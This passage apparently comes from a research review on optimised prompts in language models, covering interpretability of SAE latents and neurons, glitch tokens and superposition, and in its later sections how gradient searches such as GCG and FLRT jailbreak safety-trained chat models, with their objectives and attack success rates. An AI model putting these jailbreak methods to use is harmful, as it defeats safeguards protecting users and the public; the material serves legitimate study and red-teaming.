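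However, ten million tokens is a small corpus. In the related test, the corpus result improved by about 0.025 with every doubling of the corpus. If the same trend held here, the corpus would have to double eight times, to about 2.6 billion tokens, to match a single generated text. Scanning that much text takes a lot of computation for one direction, but is reasonable if the same scan covers thousands.

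The results for SAE latents are weaker. A batch of eight generated texts activated 89% of the latents that the researchers had held back from training, but beat the highest corpus activation on only about 30%. The method never activated 6.5% of them. Its advantage was clearer for steering vectors, which are directions added to the residual stream to push a model's output towards a concept. A language model asked to pick the concept from ten options was right 96% of the time after reading eight generated texts, and 61% of the time after reading eight corpus texts. The concept was known in advance, so this is good evidence that the generated texts can reveal what a direction represents.

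### Descriptions that proved misleading

SAEs have too many latents for people to label by hand. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, publishes descriptions that language models write after reading strongly activating texts. If the texts for a latent are unrepresentative, its description will probably be wrong.

Graham and colleagues found two such cases. The top corpus examples for one latent suggested that it fires mainly on recent celebrities, but EPO found inputs mentioning famous people from the past that activated it more strongly. Another latent fires mostly on the number "1", which its published description did not convey. The texts GPT-4o wrote from that description barely activated the latent, while EPO found inputs that activated it strongly without using the description.

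One can test a latent's description without gradients by asking a language model to write texts that fit it and measuring whether they activate the latent. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this test to train a model that writes descriptions. The model learned to prefer descriptions whose texts produced high activations over plausible ones whose texts did not. One latent in Gemma 2 9B had a published description about web development, but a text about HTML written to fit it produced an activation of zero. The new description referred to the programming language Dart and the related Flutter toolkit, and a text based on it reached 135.5, above the recorded maximum of 80.6.

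One text that fails to activate a feature doesn't prove the feature's description wrong, but the overall results also suggest that descriptions can be wrong. In one of the two Gemma 2 9B layers tested, Neuronpedia's default descriptions scored 21% on a measure of whether they help a language model write activating text. GPT-5's descriptions scored 39% and SAEExplainer's scored 46%. Training scored each description by the highest activation among its texts, so a description could do well by covering only the strongest trigger.

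### Getting a high score for the wrong reason

A search may also raise the target quantity without telling the researcher much. ContextBench includes 100 short stories in which a method must rewrite one sentence so that the model predicts a different next word. In one story, a politician proposes a healthcare plan and economists find it to be "sound", and the aim is to change the prediction to "rash". A person might write that the politician had done no research. EPO produced a nonsensical sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely, but in its medical sense.

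The objective here was the logit of "rash" relative to "sound", and it did not specify which meaning of "rash" was intended. Graham and colleagues inspected 20 stories to see how common such shortcuts were. EPO had inserted the target word into the sentence in eight of them, and EPO-Assist in two. They found few cases of double meanings or of conjunctions that reverse a sentence's implication, such as a "however" added after a sentence about new locks and alarms, which changed the prediction from "secure" to "vulnerable". Banning the target word, as Thompson and colleagues did with "dog", would eliminate the most common shortcut.

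GPT-4o, which knew the target word, beat EPO on 87.5% of the stories, so access to gradients brings little benefit on this task. Whether a shortcut is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to know. If a latent that is thought to represent hasty decisions also fired on skin conditions, the "rash" prompt would reveal something important about the latent. In the story task, it only shows that the word has two meanings.

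### From the strongest input to what a unit does

The inputs that activate a unit most do not necessarily show what it represents. The best-known evidence for this comes from corpus examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT and examined those that most activated each of a sample of final-layer neurons. For neuron 221, the top sentences from three of the collections each suggested a convincing but different pattern. Those from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with dates, and those from novels showed people taking things out of pockets and bags.

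This wasn't peculiar to neuron 221. The neurons studied had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had been chosen for high activation or at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, against 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, so a clear pattern isn't evidence that a direction has any special role in the model.

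Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. Sentences from different collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in each collection come from different places. Sentences close together in that space also tend to be alike, so a group near the edge of a region will usually have something in common. And people are good at finding patterns, with some annotators reporting nearly three times as many per set as others. The researchers did find some consistency. For about 2% of the pairs of neurons and common words they checked, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the activation rose in all four collections, far more pairs than chance would produce. Some directions therefore seem to have a consistent meaning, but a list of top sentences is a poor way to identify them.

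Optimisation removes the dependence on a particular collection of text, but the results can still depend on the starting prompt. If a unit has three kinds of trigger, a search may find only the one that is easiest to reach from that prompt.

Looking only at extremes can also mislead, even if the search finds the true maximum. Other kinds of text activate the "example" neuron more weakly but perhaps far more often, and those activations also add to the residual stream in proportion to their size. Suppose that phrases about examples activate a neuron at 8 on one token in 10,000, and unrelated text activates it at 2 on one token in 100. Over 10,000 tokens, the example phrases contribute 8 and the unrelated text contributes 200. Calling this an "example" neuron would correctly describe its strongest response but miss most of what it adds to the stream.

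The most direct test of the inference went against it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues asked a language model to describe SAE latents from either their generated texts or ordinary corpus passages, and the descriptions from generated texts were worse. They report that these texts are less varied than corpus examples, which may be part of the reason.

### Levels, seeds and fluency limits

One remedy is to sample texts at several levels of activation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of a latent that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. A description based on a few strong examples could easily miss one of the two. In the paper's proposed test, a language model uses only the description to rank three texts by activation, one each from the low, medium and high parts of the latent's range. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six.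 *SAGE* (2025) addresses the same problem with an agent that proposes several explanations for a latent, tests them on the model and revises them.

Running the search from many starting points reduces the risk of settling on a poor local optimum. Cardoso and colleagues found that repeated GCG runs from the same prompt typically differed by about 20% of the highest corpus activation, so the random choices within a run matter too. ADAPT keeps three groups of prompts that don't compete with one another, partly to provide independent examples of what activates a latent. But because every run maximises activation, more runs won't reveal a second meaning that produces only moderate activations unless the researcher also searches for those.

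Evidence that fluency limits help is mixed. They make it less likely that a result depends on text the model would never encounter, and Thompson and colleagues think they make prompts easier to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues tested this by adding a fluency penalty to GCG. Heavier penalties lowered activations, and a moderate one did not improve three raters' interpretability scores. With plain GCG, prompts with higher activations tended to be easier to interpret (a correlation of 0.645), and most prompts whose activations exceeded the corpus maximum were clear despite being disfluent.

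However, the raters, one of whom was an author of the paper, could see an explanation of each latent and its top corpus examples. Their scores therefore measure whether someone can recognise a known pattern in a strange prompt, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. The scale also slightly penalised novelty. A prompt could get five out of five only if its pattern closely matched the corpus examples, and one that showed the same pattern in another language, such as "ejemplo" instead of "for example", would get four.

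## Why do extreme activations lead to unplanned behaviour?

Training uses ordinary text, so a model's later layers mostly receive activations within an ordinary range. Optimised prompts can push activations outside that range, as EPO's prompts did for the SAE latents that Graham and colleagues tested. Tripling a neuron's activation triples what it adds to the residual stream, and training may never have shaped how later layers respond to such a large addition.

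A very large contribution also weakens the other signals in the residual stream, because most transformers rescale the stream to a standard length before each layer processes it. Suppose one unit contributes a vector of length 3, and the rest of the stream is a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. After rescaling to a total length of 1, the rest of the stream has a length of 0.96. If a prompt raises the unit's contribution to 30, the rest shrinks to 0.32. Every other signal, including whatever represents the user's request, reaches the next layer at about a third of its former strength.

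This is a general reason to expect unplanned behaviour, but it can't be used to tell which inputs cause it. Researchers have proposed three more specific explanations, which could all be true at once. First, some inputs contain tokens that rarely appeared in the training data. Second, many unrelated features can add up to a false signal because they share dimensions. Third, the input may give an attacker more freedom than they need to control the output.

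### Tokens that training barely touched

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) came across the best-known cases while working on a form of dreaming, in which they optimised prompts to make GPT-2 produce a chosen next word. To see how the model's token embeddings were arranged, they grouped them into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each one. The clusters mostly made sense, but the same few baffling tokens kept turning up at the centres, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". They found these tokens through the clustering rather than the prompt optimisation.

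When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it returned "distribute". For "TheNitromeFan" it returned "182". A version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions gave stranger replies, including claims not to have heard, insults, spellings of unrelated words and "You are a banana." Some replies also changed between runs at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token and should therefore give the same reply each time. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several tokens had almost equal scores, so that tiny rounding errors determined which one the model picked.

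They then tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and 374 remained after two rounds of filtering. They classed 241 of these as merely confusing in isolation (ChatGPT turned "bsite" into "website") and 133 as truly weird. Such tokens became known as glitch tokens.

In a follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins showed three models a few examples of strings being copied, then gave them a new string to copy. GPT-J, an open model with GPT-2's vocabulary, copied 17 of 85 glitch tokens, but all 100 ordinary words and all 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits. The two GPT-2 models copied 18 and 43 of the glitch tokens, and at least 82 of the 100 strings in each of the other groups. Since all three models copied most of the nonsense strings, which are highly improbable text, improbability alone is not enough to cause this failure. This matters because many optimised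 prompts look like nonsense.

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the tokens had played little part in training, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) provided much better evidence. Developers usually build the tokenizer before training the model, often from different text. The standard method, byte-pair encoding, repeatedly merges neighbouring fragments that often occur together. A username that recurs in the tokenizer's text can therefore get its own token, even if it almost never appears in the model's training text. Land and Bartolo traced several such tokens in one coding model to a single document that demonstrated long variable names by repeating Latin filler text.

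Apart from weight decay, which routinely shrinks the weights, training in most models changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears. An unused token's embedding therefore stays near its random starting value or drifts towards zero. When the token appears in a prompt, the first layer receives a vector whose effects training never corrected. Land and Bartolo searched for such tokens by looking for unusually short input embeddings, or for output embeddings that resemble those of tokens known to be unused. On OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public, both measures correlated closely with how often each token occurred in that data.

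Land and Bartolo tested suspected under-trained tokens with repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely to come next. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. They tested 993 suspects in each of two models of similar size, and confirmed 14 in Pythia 6.7B and 178 in OLMo v1.7 7B. Both models use essentially the same tokenizer, which was built from the Pile. Pythia also trained on the Pile, whereas OLMo trained on other data. The models differ in other ways too, but the gap is what one would expect if a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's were the main cause.

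Severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary in the models tested. Replacing a tokenizer removes its under-trained tokens but can introduce new ones. GPT-4o, which has a newer tokenizer than GPT-4, failed on several tokens that apparently came from Chinese advertisements. Some suspected under-trained tokens from Claude 2's tokenizer caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3.

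There is less evidence on the newest commercial models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of glitch tokens in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but its own experiments cover ten open models, where an average of 14.9% of the vocabulary was faulty. A token counted as faulty if the model could not repeat it, spell it or count its characters. A model may still use such a token well in a sentence, so the 14.9% figure doesn't mean the problem has become many times worse since 2024.

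Their repair is more informative. It replaces a faulty token with smaller tokens that spell exactly the same string, and it fixed 85% of the faulty tokens without changing the model. The characters stayed the same, so the fault must depend on how the tokenizer had packaged them. (Smaller tokens would make spelling and counting easier even for a well-trained token, so the repair says less about under-training as such.)

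An optimiser can also look for glitch tokens directly. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes GlitchMiner, which uses gradients to find tokens that make the model's next-token prediction as uncertain as possible. But under-training can't explain every extreme activation, because some of the strongest triggers for the "example" neuron, such as "for example", consist of common tokens.

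### Unrelated features that add up

The usual name for packing more features into a network than it has dimensions is superposition. Its cost is interference, which means that activating one feature slightly raises or lowers the readings of others because their directions overlap. If every feature direction has length 1, the reading on a target direction is

reading = a + Σ aᵢ × cᵢ

where a is the target feature's own strength, aᵢ is the strength of another feature and cᵢ is the cosine between that feature's direction and the target.

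Suppose the target feature is absent (a = 0), but 20 unrelated features are active, each with a strength of 1.5 and a cosine of 0.1 with the target. Each adds 0.15 to the dot product, for a total of 3.0. Any part of the model that reads only the target direction receives the same value as if the target feature were present at strength 3.0. The dot product doesn't reflect that most of the combined vector points elsewhere. If the 20 directions are at right angles to one another, the combined vector has a length of 6.7 and a cosine of only 0.45 with the target.

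Ordinary text rarely produces such a total. If only two of the 20 features are active, the false reading is 0.3. If all 20 are active but each cosine is equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1, the contributions mostly cancel. The standard deviation of the total is then 0.67, and all 20 cosines are positive in about one case in a million. An optimiser searches for such cases by keeping whichever tokens raise the reading.

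*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that a network can filter out small errors by learning a negative bias, which subtracts a fixed amount from each reading, after which any negative result becomes zero. With a bias of −1, the false reading of 0.3 disappears, but the one of 3.0 still gets through as 2.0. The protection therefore works only while total interference stays limited. The mathematics behind superposition guarantees accurate readings only under random conditions, which an attacker's input doesn't meet.

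The cosine of 0.1 is fairly generous, though. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016, and at that value it would take 128 features to reach 3.0. Learned features aren't arranged at random, so some pairs will overlap much more. The arithmetic shows that interference could produce a high activation, but finding out how often it does would take experiments.

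*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism in more detail in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained a network to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in its favour, and made it pass that evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The correct class is the one with the largest total evidence, so they could recompute it after every attack and check that the attack had not changed the correct answer.

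When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks worked. The only way to change the network's answer was to change the correct one. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and took a predictable form. To move the answer from class j to class k, the best small change to an input that counts as evidence for class i is proportional to

vᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ)

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores evidence for class i, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions it reads for the other two classes. The attack therefore alters evidence for classes that have nothing to do with j or k, simply because their directions overlap. Changes found by gradient search had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, against about zero for random directions.

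The same geometry may explain why adversarial examples often fool more than one network, as Szegedy and colleagues had noticed. When correlations in the training data led separately trained networks to arrange their features almost identically, 98% of attacks on one network also worked on another, compared with only 5% when the data did not constrain the arrangement.

Results for image classifiers were more mixed. An attack that made a classifier label a truck as a car also pushed it away from "horse" and towards "ship", roughly as the overlaps predicted. On a dataset with ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the final layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Stevinson and colleagues calculated both figures from successful attacks, so attacks still worked where interference explained little about them. They conclude that superposition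 is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary.

Their experiments did not include language models, but the basic condition clearly holds there, since Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens from a vector of 4,096 numbers. It is harder to say whether optimised prompts exploit this. Most of the prompts that Cardoso and colleagues used to beat the corpus maximum showed the latent's known pattern, so they probably worked through genuine triggers. Thompson and colleagues found no obvious theme for the layer 3 neuron, which makes it a better candidate for interference, but it may just have several meanings. One could test this by splitting the residual stream on an optimised prompt into its features and comparing the target feature's own strength with the total that the others add.

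### More input than output

A simpler explanation is that an attacker can choose from far more prompts than there are possible openings to a reply. Fort argued in 2023 that the important quantity is how much of the output an attacker can control per unit of input. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token carries about 15.6 bits of information. An attacker who chooses 20 tokens therefore controls 312 bits, while fixing the first five tokens of a reply takes 78. If the possible prompts were spread evenly over the possible openings, more than 10⁷⁰ prompts would lead to each one.

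Many changes to a prompt make little difference to the reply, so an attacker may need several bits of input to control one bit of output. If controlling one bit of output takes r bits of input, a prompt of n tokens can fix about n/r tokens of the reply. At r = 10, for example, a 20-token prompt could fix only two tokens. Doubling the prompt's length doubles the number of tokens the attacker can fix, which would explain why longer prompts make better attacks. But longer prompts also give a token-by-token search more positions to improve, so their success doesn't prove that this counting argument is right.

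If this argument is right, controlling activations directly should also be far more powerful than choosing tokens. One position in a residual stream of 4,096 numbers holds about 65,000 bits at 16 bits per number, compared with 15.6 bits for a token. The German-reply experiment described earlier is consistent with this, but its unrestricted vectors were also easier to optimise, so the experiment can't separate the effect of greater capacity from that of easier optimisation.

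The counting argument implies that suitable prompts probably exist, but it doesn't establish whether a search can find them or why the model would respond badly. A prompt can also control the output in the way the developers intended, as when a user asks for a poem about cats. Widening the middle layer of Stevinson and colleagues' toy network left the number of inputs and classes unchanged. An attacker could still change the network's answer, but only by supplying evidence that made the new answer correct. An explanation of unplanned behaviour must account for why a model reacts to the wrong evidence, which interference does and counting alone does not.

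### Does the unit cause the behaviour?

All three explanations are incomplete, because a high activation changes what a model does only if later parts of the model use it. A researcher can calculate x · v for any direction v, including one that no later weights use, and the result can still track the input closely. *CRaFT* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) notes that a feature may activate strongly on harmful requests because it tracks their topic or wording, without affecting whether the model refuses.

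For a neuron, part of the effect is easy to calculate. Its direct contribution to a token's logit is

n × (d · u)

where n is its activation, d is its output weights and u is that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. (This ignores the final rescaling.) If n = 8 and d · u = 0.5, the neuron adds 4 to the logit, which multiplies the token's odds by about 55. If d · u = 0, the direct effect is zero however high the activation goes. The neuron may still act indirectly through later layers, so researchers usually change the unit and run the model again.

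A unit that is active whenever a model replies in French to a French question might cause the model to reply in French, or it might only detect that the question is in French while something else determines the language of the reply. A maximally activating input can't show which is true, because it would probably be full of French and the model would probably reply in French either way.

Ablation removes the unit's contribution and leaves everything else alone. For a direction v of length 1, this means replacing x with x − (x · v)v. Steering does the opposite, replacing x with x + αv on an input that would not normally activate the unit, where α sets the strength. The two tests together can give four results:

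| Ablation on a French question | Steering on an English question | Likely role of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Reply stays French | Reply stays English | It only tracks the input |
| Reply turns English | Reply turns French | It causes French replies |
| Reply stays French | Reply turns French | It can cause them, but so can other units |
| Reply turns English | Reply stays English | It is needed, but not enough alone |

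Some units pass such tests. Stevinson and colleagues cite work in which changing the directions for known features changed a model's output. Researchers have also removed and added the refusal direction, whose strength largely determines whether a chat model refuses.

Ablation and steering tests can both mislead. Another unit may take over when one is removed, so an ablation with no effect is weaker evidence than one with a clear effect. An activation of zero may itself be unusual for the model, so researchers often substitute the unit's average value. Steering too hard can break the model in ways largely unrelated to the unit's meaning. Adding a random direction of the same length is a sensible control, because if it has the same effect, the meaning of the chosen direction probably isn't responsible.

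When an optimised prompt produces odd behaviour, the most relevant test is to rerun the prompt while holding the target unit at an ordinary value. If the behaviour disappears, the extreme activation was probably part of the cause. If it continues, the prompt can produce it without the extreme activation, since changing a dozen tokens also affects thousands of other units.

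## How did this search become a jailbreak attack?

Interpretability researchers and people who attack language models have borrowed this search from each other several times. AutoPrompt adapted HotFlip's attack to study what models had learned, and in July 2023 GCG turned the search back into an attack. Six months later, Thompson and colleagues adapted GCG for interpretability as EPO and suggested that EPO would probably be useful for attacks too. Thompson and Sklar, two of EPO's authors, published a fluent jailbreak attack called FLRT in July 2024. Cardoso and colleagues were still using GCG for interpretability in 2026, running it on SAE latents.

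A search can maximise a neuron's activation directly, but a language model doesn't compute any single number for how fully its reply will answer a request. An attacker therefore has to choose a substitute to optimise, and that choice turned out to matter at least as much as the search.

### Forcing an affirmative opening

Ideally, an attacker would maximise the total probability of every reply that fulfils the request. There are far too many such replies to add up, so Zou and colleagues maximised the probability of an affirmative opening instead. As a harmless stand-in, suppose that developers have trained a model to refuse to write poems about cats. The attacker adds a suffix (a string of extra tokens) after the request, and searches for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is a poem about cats". This is token forcing. The search minimises

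loss = −Σ log p(target token | prompt, earlier target tokens)

which is zero when the model is certain to produce the whole opening.

The target leaves the rest of the reply open, but Zou and colleagues expected that a model that had started to agree would probably go on to comply. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) points to a related attack that supports this. When attackers can write the first words of the reply themselves, an affirmative start often produces a jailbreak.

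Zou and colleagues considered two other targets. Aiming at one complete reply would exclude many other replies that answer the request just as well, and would tie the suffix to a single request. Aiming only at the first word could produce a suffix that makes "Sure" likely by instructing the model to forget the request and tell a joke. Repeating the request in the target makes the search less likely to produce such a suffix.

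### One suffix for many requests

To test the attack, Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, which includes 500 harmful requests. With a separate suffix for each request, GCG succeeded on 99% of the requests they tried on Vicuna 7B and 56% on Llama-2-7B, a Meta chat model with stronger safety training. AutoPrompt, with the same number of tests per step, succeeded on 95% and 45%. An older Gumbel-Softmax attack succeeded on 4% and 0%.

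"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" also searched for universal suffixes, which are meant to work on any request. The search adds up the losses for several requests and chooses the replacement that lowers the total. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. A suffix built from 25 requests succeeded on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama-2-7B, a higher rate than for suffixes built separately for each request. This may be because a suffix that has to work on many requests can't rely on the quirks of any one of them.

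The loss can also be summed over several models. Zou and colleagues built suffixes on open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families and tried them on commercial models to which they had only black-box access:

| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
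| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as a success if at least one suffix worked, which makes the attack look stronger than any single prompt was. Zou and colleagues suggest that transfer to the GPT models was high because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Longer searches did not always help. In one run, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then fell. The loss on the open models did not rise again, so the suffix was probably becoming too specialised.

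### A low loss and a failed attack

Token forcing fails when a model begins affirmatively and then refuses. The model might write "Sure, here is a poem about cats, but I can't write about cats." The loss may be close to zero because the search produced the target opening, but the model hasn't written the poem.

A prompt with a lower loss can be much less likely to produce the poem. Suppose prompt A produces the opening with probability 0.95, but the model then writes the poem only 5% of the time. Prompt B produces the opening with probability 0.5, and the model then writes the poem 80% of the time. A has a much lower loss than B (0.05 against 0.69), but it produces both the opening and the poem only about 5% of the time, against 40% for B.

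Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, found this kind of reversal in strongly safety-trained models such as Llama-2 and Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. They suggest the search often produces it because the easiest way to make a model output a phrase is to put part of the phrase in the prompt for the model to repeat. This lowers the loss quickly but doesn't weaken the model's tendency to refuse, so the model refuses as soon as the phrase ends.

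The best evidence that this is a general problem comes from *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024). They ran GCG on four open models and labelled the 800 replies by hand, counting an attack as successful only if the reply was complete, on topic and realistic. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, whereas Gemma-2 usually gave the affirmative opening and then stopped, changed the subject or answered sarcastically. Lower losses came with fewer outright refusals but more of these other failures, so the failure rate stayed above 80%.

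A weak search could still have caused this. To check, Zhu and colleagues supplied the target opening themselves, simulating a search that always forced the model to produce it. Direct refusals disappeared, but overall success did not rise much, so a better optimiser alone could not have solved the problem.

A fixed opening can also be needlessly hard to produce. For one harmful request, Thompson and Sklar measured the probability that Llama-3-8B would start its reply with "Here" at about 4 in a million, and with "Sure" at about 8 in a quadrillion. Targeting "Sure" instead of "Here" adds about 20 to the starting loss, and the search has to remove that extra loss for no obvious benefit.

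### Copying a model that doesn't refuse

Thompson and Sklar addressed this by comparing the model under attack with a copy they had trained further on harmful replies to undo its safety training. Developers using the method for red teaming may not need to make such a copy, since they often have a version of their model from before its safety training.

The copy receives the plain request and writes the beginning of a reply. The victim receives the request with the attacker's text around it, followed by the same partial reply. The search then changes the attacker's text so that the victim's predictions at each position of the reply resemble the copy's. This is a form of distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", but here only the student's prompt changes and the weights of both models stay fixed.

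One version compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token x:

L = −(1/K) Σᵢ Σₓ p_copy(x | request, t₁…tᵢ₋₁) × log p_victim(x | attack prompt, t₁…tᵢ₋₁)

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the partial reply, and K is the number of positions compared. (The paper prints the two distributions in the opposite order, but its statement that this loss differs from the usual distillation loss only by a constant is true only in the order given here.)

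In the cat example, suppose the copy gives "Whiskers" a probability of 0.9 as the next token after the opening. The victim, which is about to reverse its answer, gives it a probability of 0.01. Token forcing doesn't score this position because the opening is already complete. The new loss adds at least 0.9 × 4.6, or about 4.1, to the sum over positions, so the search favors inputs that prevent the reversal. The loss doesn't penalize a reversal that happens after the K positions end.

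The loss also constrains wording less than token forcing does. If the copy gives "Here" a probability of 60% and "Sure" 30%, the loss is lowest when the victim assigns the same probabilities, so the victim doesn't have to become certain of either word. Thompson and Sklar add that text written by a model closely related to the victim is more likely to be something the victim could produce.

The other version compares the two residual streams at one chosen layer:

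L = (1/K) Σᵢ ‖x_victim,i − x_copy,i‖²

where each x is the vector at position i of the reply. An attack with this loss targets the inside of the model, as dreaming does, but matching an activation pattern is different from maximising a unit. Expanding the square for one position, with x for the victim and y for the copy, gives

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² − 2(x · y) + ‖y‖²

The middle term rewards activation in the copy's direction, much as EPO would. The first term penalises length, so overshooting the target increases the loss as much as undershooting it by the same distance. If y is (3, 0), then x = (3, 0) gives a loss of zero. Raising x to (9, 0) would triple the activation along that direction, which a maximising search would favour, but it would raise this loss to 36. The target is a pattern that the copy produces when it answers an ordinary request, and it needn't be extreme for any single unit.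 FLRT's prompts are therefore optimised inputs, but they aren't maximally activating inputs in the strict sense.

Zhu and colleagues raise two doubts about distillation. The copy may behave in a way that no prompt can induce in the victim, in which case the loss will stop falling. If the copy could answer in many different ways, a few sample replies may also represent its behaviour poorly. Zhu and colleagues note that token forcing is the special case of distillation in which the copy always gives the same opening.

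### Fluency, and how the search cheated

FLRT takes its fluency penalty almost unchanged from EPO. The penalty is the average cross-entropy of the user's whole message, including the request. Because an attacker needs only one working prompt, FLRT uses a single fixed weight for the penalty instead of EPO's eight, and keeps a store of the best prompts found so far.

A penalty measured by one model was easy to exploit. The search found prompts that Llama-2 scored as fluent but that made no sense to a human reader, one of them with a perplexity of 17.6, below the average for ordinary text. It also repeated the same token dozens of times, because a model that has seen a word several times in a row expects to see it again. Thompson and Sklar responded by averaging the cross-entropy over two or three models, which are less likely to share the same blind spot, and by adding a penalty for repetition:

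R = (1/M) Σ (count − 1)^1.5

The sum covers every distinct token in the prompt, and M is the prompt's length. A token that appears twice adds 1 to the sum, one that appears five times adds 8, and one that appears ten times adds 27. The penalty for repeating "the" is the same as for any other token, which the paper acknowledges is a flaw.

The full objective, which the search minimises, is

L_total = L_opening + L_matching + average over models of (c₁ × H + c₂ × R)

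where H is the cross-entropy and c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the two penalties. L_opening is ordinary token forcing, which FLRT keeps for the first few tokens of the reply, and L_matching is either of the two distillation losses on the rest.

FLRT proposes changes by sampling tokens to which a language model assigns high probability at that point in the text, whereas GCG uses the gradient. FLRT takes this idea from an earlier attack called BEAST. It then measures the full loss for each resulting prompt to find which of these fluent proposals also help the attack. The search can insert and delete tokens as well as replace them. It doesn't need gradients, but it is still a white-box attack because it needs the victim's weights to make the copy and, in one version, the victim's activations.

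A prompt can be fluent from one token to the next without being coherent as a whole. When Thompson and Sklar started from long strings of random tokens, patches of English, French and Japanese formed in different parts of the same prompt and grew until they met. They avoided this by starting from an empty prompt or from text a person had written.

They also recommend storing prompts as text instead of lists of tokens. A search might place the tokens "ban" and "ana" side by side, but if someone pastes the result into a chat window, the tokenizer will read "banana" as one token and the model will receive a different input from the one the search tested.

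### FLRT's results

FLRT reached an ASR of 96% on Llama-2-7B, with a perplexity of 33, when it optimised a separate prompt for each AdvBench request. GCG reached 56%, with a perplexity of more than 100,000. COLD-Attack, the best earlier fluent attack in the comparison, had a lower perplexity of 26.5 but an ASR of 67%. FLRT also reached 93% on Llama-3-8B and 95% on Phi-3, although the Phi-3 prompts were much less fluent, with a perplexity of 287.

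The gap between 56% and 96% is probably real, but its size is uncertain. GPT-4o judged the replies to FLRT's prompts, while early GCG-style evaluations often searched for refusal phrases. The phrase list in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which follows Zou and colleagues, includes "illegal" and "OpenAI", so a fully compliant reply would count as a failed attack if it mentioned that something was illegal. FLRT also changed the objective, the search and the prompt length together. Thompson and Sklar found that longer prompts reached lower losses, so distillation can't explain the whole gap.

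The perplexity of 33 also makes the prompts seem more readable than they are. These runs used neither the repetition penalty nor the average over several models, and Thompson and Sklar report that the prompts often repeat tokens. Their low perplexity therefore comes partly from repetition, which the omitted penalties are meant to prevent.

A second experiment did use both penalties. Thompson and Sklar optimised one universal prompt on ten requests and three models, then tested it on other AdvBench requests and other models:

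| Model | Used to build the prompt? | ASR on new requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Yes | 90% |
| Phi-3-mini | Yes | 88% |
| Vicuna 7B | Yes | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 69% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | No | 15% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | No | 14% |
| GPT-4o | No | 12% |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 3% |

The universal prompt's perplexity averaged 118 on the three models used to build it. The prompt worked far better on new requests than on new models. FLRT had succeeded on 93% of requests when it attacked Llama-3-8B directly, so that model is not an especially difficult target. The universal prompt seems to have exploited something that the first three models shared and Llama-3 lacked. Model family doesn't explain the difference, because Llama-2, one of the three, comes from the same developer as Llama-3.

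Thompson and Sklar tested which parts of the prompt mattered: a long, dreamlike passage before the request or a shorter set of formatting instructions after it. Removing the passage lowered the attack success rate on Llama-2 from 90% to 43%, while removing the instructions lowered it to 1%. The passage therefore did almost nothing alone but roughly doubled the success rate when combined with the instructions, and they could not explain why.

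### Later suffix attacks

The most effective later changes were to the objective. Zhu and colleagues kept token forcing but chose different openings for each model and request. They selected openings that the victim model was already fairly likely to produce and that usually led to a complete answer when supplied directly. On Llama-3, this raised GCG's ASR from 14% to 80% when the search could write the entire prompt. On Gemma-2, ASR rose from 7% to 51%. Safety training had apparently trained these models to recover from the standard opening but not from less familiar ones. None of the replies, though, contained materially harmful information that wasn't already available on the internet.

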